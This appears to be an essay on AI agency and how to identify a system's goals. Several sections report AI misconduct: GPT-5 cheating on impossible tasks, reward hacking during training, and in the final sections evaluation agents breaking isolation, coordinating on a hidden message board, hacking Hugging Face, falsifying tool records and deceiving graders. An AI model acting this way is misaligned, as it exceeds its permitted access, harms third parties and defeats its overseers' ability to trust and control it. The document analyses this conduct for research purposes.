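Language models meet a weaker version of the first requirement fairly easily. *Against Coercion* (2026) requires only weak reasons-responsiveness, which a system has if, in at least some other scenario, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. The paper says that current language models arguably show some responsiveness. GPT-5's behaviour on the impossible tasks supports this, since it cheated far less when the instructions gave it a clear reason to stop. But this standard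 is so weak that a model would also meet it if it ignored every error message and stopped only when someone mentioned a fire.

*Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) describes the ability even more loosely, as adjusting behaviour in response to new information or reasons. A thermostat adjusts to new information whenever the room cools, so Fischer and Ravizza can't have meant this.

A system can also respond to some reasons and miss the ones behind them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) recounts Mecacci's example of a self-driving car that responds well to reasons to slow down or yield to a pedestrian, but not to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A coding agent might return "None" only because a test requires it, or also because it has understood that the page should say "No reviews yet". Researchers could distinguish these cases by changing the test and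 leaving the page as it is.

The second requirement, taking responsibility, is harder for a language model to meet. A model can write "I broke this function", but it may write this only because programmers often do. The guidance theorist can reply that spiders guide their movements without taking responsibility for anything.

Ovenden's argument also helps the guidance theorist. He describes a case in which someone acts through a suitably responsive process and has taken responsibility for it but, intuitively, doesn't guide the action. If he is right, taking responsibility for a mechanism doesn't make its corrections the agent's own. A coding agent wouldn't guide the harness's retries just by describing them as its own work.

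Others object to how an AI comes to respond to reasons. *The Specification Trap* (2025) says that a system whose responsiveness consists entirely in optimisation against a fixed reward fits the functional description of responding to reasons but lacks the process that constitutes it. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, develops a related argument from the following premises:

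1. Designers or biology must fix a reinforcement learner's reward function in advance, because it defines what counts as success.
2. If the reward function favours cheese over grapes, an agent that knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes can only choose cheese.
3. Learning can't change the reward function, because learning depends on it.
4. An agent in this position with a bad reward function isn't responsible for the bad things it does.

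Adding randomness would only make the agent less predictable. Giving it a second reward function for choosing the first wouldn't help either, because someone would have to fix the second in advance.

CoinRun seems to be a counterexample, because the training rewarded getting the coin but the policy learned to move right. However, Sripada's second premise is about agents that know what their actions are worth, and he could say that the policy never learned this. A stronger reply is that his argument is about responsibility, not action. He leaves open whether people are also reinforcement learners. If they are, his argument implies that nobody is truly responsible for anything, but people would still act, for example by raising a hand or crossing a room.

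### List's three conditions

List sets a standard that more systems could meet. He says that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

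He defines the third condition with two tests. The system wouldn't have performed the action without the state, and with the state, it would also have performed the action in similar circumstances. For example, a person's intention to vote yes can make the difference to whether she raises her arm. The Sokoban experiments come close to these tests, because changing the network's route for a box usually changed where the network pushed it.

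List argues that a program can have alternatives even if it always gives the same output for the same input, because possibility depends on the level of description. The exact state of every circuit may allow only one next step, while a description in terms of goals and beliefs allows several. He compares this with a person who always orders a non-alcoholic drink and still has a choice, even though her friends can predict the order.

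List decides whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. A thermostat and a chess computer both fail because we can explain them well enough as mechanisms. List leaves open whether any current AI passes. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that Martela thinks some agents built on language models already do.

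A guidance theorist can object that this makes the verdict depend on how much we know. Researchers have already worked out much of how the Sokoban network builds a route. If they worked out the rest, the network might no longer count as an agent, like the chess computer, although nothing in it would have changed. List can answer that a good explanation is evidence of agency, not what agency consists in, so learning more would only correct a mistaken verdict. But then we need to know what agency does consist in. Frankfurt's account gives an answer that doesn't depend on our explanations, because whether something in a system would correct an error is a fact about the system.

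List also considers the objection that AI systems act only when someone prompts them, which resembles Barandiaran and Almendros's complaint that language models mostly react. He replies that a system can have free will while it is working but not while it waits, much as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant. This seems right for the coding agent, which makes many decisions between the user's request and its final message.

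### What depends on the facts and what on the word

Several of these disagreements are about how the systems work. Keshet says that models learn by predicting the next piece of human text and that training doesn't use sampling. This is true of the first stage of training, but Barandiaran and Almendros explain that later stages use reinforcement learning on text the model itself produced. They also say that a language model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it, but some reasoning models now stop and write "Wait" without help, at least after errors that researchers have planted. Neither correction refutes the theory in question, because Keshet could make the same claim about meaning however the models were trained, and a model that catches its errors still doesn't maintain itself.

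Other disagreements would remain if everyone knew all the facts. Nobody thinks that a language model has a metabolism, so whether it needs one to be an agent depends partly on why we want the concept. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that definitions of "agent" vary with their purposes, and prefer to give each system a profile of seven capacities:

1. representation
2. goal-directedness
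3. expectation
4. decision-making
5. planning and self-monitoring
6. learning
7. autonomy

They are willing to use the word "agent" for a sponge larva and for a robot vacuum that maps the room and checks for dust, as long as we remember how little each can do.

A biologist who wants to know how minds arose has good reason to group bacteria with people and leave out chatbots. A court has different needs. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal agency from moral agency and notes that an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it isn't a moral agent. For example, a company can sign a contract and be sued over it, whether or not the company is a moral agent. A programmer looking for a fault in a coding agent needs neither concept, but she needs to know whether the model or the harness made the last correction.

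Some of the remaining disputes are about more than words. Agreeing on a definition of "agent" would not settle whether a state in a network can mean something to the network, and nobody has yet designed an experiment that would. The same is true of what makes a correction belong to a whole system instead of one of its parts, which is why "disputed" appears so often under guidance.

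## Whether calling a system an agent changes how its goals should be read

Even if philosophers agreed that a certain system is an agent, someone would still have to find out what its goal is. People use the word "goal" for at least four things:

- the reward that the optimizer used in training;
- the instruction that someone gave the system;
- the goal that best predicts the system's behaviour;
- the goal that a state inside the system represents.

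Suppose a company trains a robot vacuum cleaner by reinforcement learning and rewards it for each gram of dust it picks up. In the training rooms, most of the dust lies along the walls. A customer spills flour in the middle of her kitchen and tells the robot to clean the floor, but it goes round the edge of the room and leaves the flour. "Follow the walls" predicts this better than "pick up dust" or "clean the floor". Engineers then look inside the network and find a state that represents the next corner. When they change that state, the robot heads for a different corner.

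The robot's reward was for dust, its instruction was to clean the floor, the best prediction is that it will follow the walls, and the only goal it represents internally is reaching the next corner.

### What each ground for agency supports

Different reasons for calling the robot an agent support different claims about its goal. If it goes back to the wall after a child pushes it away, feedback makes it tend towards a particular state, being next to a wall. If it has control in Shepherd's sense, its goal is whatever its plan-state represents, in this case the next corner. Its training history gives it the function of picking up dust, and by that standard it fails when it misses the flour, even though it follows the walls perfectly.

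We can infer less about the goal from guidance, since the robot could steer around a chair leg in pursuit of almost any goal. None of these grounds makes the customer's instruction the robot's goal unless the robot uses that instruction to decide where to go.

The robot's repeated return to the wall is evidence only that it tends towards walls. If we call it an agent for that reason, and assume that agents pursue their goals, we can easily switch from one of these goals to another and conclude without evidence that it will look for dust wherever the dust is.

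### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's predictive test for beliefs and desires into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG compares random guesses about a system's behavior with predictions that assume the system is pursuing a stated goal.

A system can pursue a goal without being very good at it, so the predictions have to allow for mistakes. For a single choice, let U(a) be how well action a is expected to serve the goal. The predicted probability of that action is

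p(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(b))

where the sum covers every available action b. The number β represents competence. At zero the system chooses at random, and as β rises it takes the best action more and more often. If there are n actions to choose from, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[ln p(a)] − ln(1/n)

where E is the average over what the system actually does. For a series of choices, the scores add up.

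In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse knows whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best value of β predicts exactly that, so

MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the measure is meant to show how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental. They add that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

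Researchers can also use the measure to search many possible goals for the one that best predicts a policy's actions. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world where the player had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. They calculated the best possible policy for larger and larger goal areas. As the task became easier, the policy's score for the true reward fell, because doing well was weaker evidence that it was aiming at anything. But its score for the best-predicting goal stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward did. The reward and the best-predicting goal can therefore differ even when training has worked perfectly.

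The measure also cannot always distinguish an end from a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices can affect a target only through some intermediate result, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the target. For example, if a mouse can get cheese only by pressing a lever, it will score at least as high for pressing the lever as for getting the cheese.

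### Whether language models try as hard as they can

A low score may mean that a system is incompetent, not that it lacks the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to correct for this by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

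In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had an error of around 10%. To find out how well the model could measure, the team also tested it on measuring alone. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, towers built with the model's best measuring would average 16.8 cm, and its actual towers average 16.2 cm. The model then gains 1.2 cm over random out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

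Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

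The test covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. The score alone doesn't show whether a model that stops after one measurement is weakly pursuing the tower goal or strongly pursuing brevity. These models are also too old for their scores to be strong evidence about the agents of 2026.

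### The case against an objective measure

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen for it.

One of their examples is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. MEG gives every way of moving a score of zero, because none affects whether the mouse gets cheese. A hungry mouse that searches every corner therefore scores the same as one that wanders about. This is the goal-failure objection again, and it is a good one against MEG as a definition of having a goal.

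They also raise a version of the goal-indeterminacy objection. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Its goal may even depend on facts outside the mouse. If a mouse has learned to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow, we might not be able to tell from studying its brain that it is looking for cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, to show that goals are also hard to find inside a system. They then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights, and these did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, but this is too strong, because a network may represent a goal in its activity even if nobody can read the goal from its weights. The Sokoban researchers found routes in the network's activity and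 changed its moves by altering those routes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly decoded a rough map from a language model moving through a grid, including the approximate position of its goal. The model's actions broadly agreed with the map, but this alone doesn't show that the map guided them.

The general argument is stronger than the experiment, but it supports a narrower conclusion. A mountain's height depends on whether we measure from sea level or from the sea floor, but once we have chosen, its height is a matter of fact. Likewise, anyone who scores the mouse for the goal of getting cheese will get 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues say that their results depend heavily on which variables they measure, and that a low score may only mean that they measured the wrong ones. So researchers can objectively compare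 the goals they have thought to describe, but they can't conclude from the comparison that one of these is the system's only real goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in practice, but they would prefer to observe systems in realistic simulations without first deciding what goals those systems have. This makes sense for catching dangerous behaviour, but a simulation can't cover every situation. To predict what a system will do in a new situation, people need some idea of what its past behaviour had in common.

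### Dung's degrees of agency

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, agrees with Dennett that a system has a goal, in a minimal sense, if attributing the goal helps us predict, understand or control what it does. Unlike Rajcic and Søgaard, he thinks that such goals consist in objective patterns of behaviour rather than existing only relative to an observer. He also recognises a more demanding sense, in which the system must choose actions by their predicted outcomes, much as in forward search, rather than from habit.

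Experiments on animals can distinguish pursuit of a goal from habit. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing. The rat will press less if it was pursuing the food, but will keep pressing if it was acting from habit.

Dung rates systems on five dimensions, including goal-directedness. He uses these dimensions to ask which AI systems might seek power, for example by gathering resources useful for whatever goal they have.

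| Dimension | What it covers | How it bears on power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and maintaining them | Necessary, since behaviour without goals won't systematically aim at power |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and learning from experience | Without it, people can stop the system by no longer prompting it |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | Without it, people can refuse to carry out what the system proposes |
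| Planning | Pursuing goals over a long period | Gaining power over people would probably take many steps |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons and reflecting on them | Unclear, since reflection might make a system less predictable or less inclined to seek power |

Dung says that a language model on its own lacks efficacy. A harness supplies it, so the same model can be much more of an agent in one product than in another. He thinks a system with little autonomy or efficacy could still be dangerous, because people could use it to harm others, it could deceive the people it depends on, or it might find ways to become more independent. He also says it is controversial to assume that agency is what makes power-seeking AI dangerous.

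His account shows how much could go wrong if we misread a system's goal. A vacuum cleaner that follows walls leaves some flour on the floor, whereas a system with the same fault but more efficacy and foresight could do far more damage. But the ratings don't identify the goal, since two systems could have the same rating on every dimension while one looks for dust and the other for walls.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

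In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program to obtain a flag, a piece of text that served as proof. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other method would fail. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

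Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, judge that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. They report several facts that support this:

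- The agents had already found a way to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks.
- They believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.
- Many were already very confident that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a proper solution.
- They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked.

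The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. An agent's stated reasons may not match the computation behind its actions, but the messages are especially good evidence because other agents read them and acted on them.

But nobody could read all this in the six days that the investigators spent at OpenAI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model also ran about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues say that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and that they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool records that agents had falsified, though the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators couldn't question the unreleased research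 model that ran most of the agents.

OpenAI's own technical report describes the motive differently. It calls the behaviour reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend, and treats the break-in as an attempt to cheat by finding or stealing solutions online. The two accounts partly agree, since OpenAI also found that agents tried to deceive the automated graders, but they differ over what the agents hoped to get from Hugging Face.

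OpenAI also uses the word "goal" in more than one sense. Its technical report says the agents attacked Hugging Face "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Both statements can be true if the first goal is what the agents were trying to achieve and the second is what they were instructed to do.

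According to the technical report, OpenAI also reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had sometimes earned a reward. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs. This supports the view that training selected for passing by whatever means worked, although it doesn't show what any particular agent wanted from Hugging Face.

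### What each reading predicts

Another possibility is that many agents were simply helping others. Wijk and colleagues report that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do that. However, the agents that recruited these volunteers often chose ones with little budget left, and told one that it had no score to lose.

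Researchers could test the three readings by rerunning the agents in a sealed copy of the evaluation and changing one thing at a time. Each column of the table shows what a competent system should do if it has only the motive at the top and believes what the researchers tell it.

| What changes | Steal the answers | Learn to fool the scorer | Help the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already has the correct flag | Stops looking | Keeps looking | Keeps looking if others need help |
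| It learns that the scorer checks only the flag | Looks until it has the flag | Stops looking | Keeps looking if others need help |
| It has no contact with other agents | Looks anyway | Looks anyway | Doesn't look |
| It learns that nobody will score its run | Stops looking | Stops looking | Keeps looking if others need help |

The first change is close to what happened in July, when agents that could already produce the flags joined the break-in anyway. That counts against theft of answers as the main motive, but it doesn't help decide between the other two readings. The last change is like making the rat's food unappealing, because it removes only the value of a pass.

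The readings also suggest different precautions. If the agents wanted answers, hiding the answers better should help. If they wanted to fool the scorer, removing the impossible tasks and telling the agents how the scoring works would make more sense. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If the agents were helping one another, cutting off their communication should have the largest effect.

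The motive may also have depended on the instructions, as GPT-5's cheating on impossible tasks did. In a later test, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym when run with the harness and standing instructions of its public ChatGPT product. If the models had been determined to pass by any means, these changes should have made much less difference.

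### Whether the word "agent" adds anything

The predictions in the table depend on the system's motive, its beliefs about the scorer, and whether it is competent enough to act on both. They don't depend on calling the system an agent, so a philosopher who thinks only living things can be agents could make the same predictions and run the same tests.

Calling a system an agent suggests that it will try another way when the first one fails. That is a useful warning for a security team, because blocking one route won't stop such a system. But the team needs evidence that its particular system behaves this way, and with that evidence it can expect another attempt whether or not it calls the system an agent.

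The word "agent" can also make a goal seem more settled than it is. OpenAI calls the agents a "collective" and says that the collective successfully completed its objectives. If the objective was to get into Hugging Face's systems, the agents succeeded. But Wijk and colleagues say activity there fell off partly because the agents weren't finding anything that would help them trick the scorer. If they were looking for that kind of help, they failed even though they broke in.
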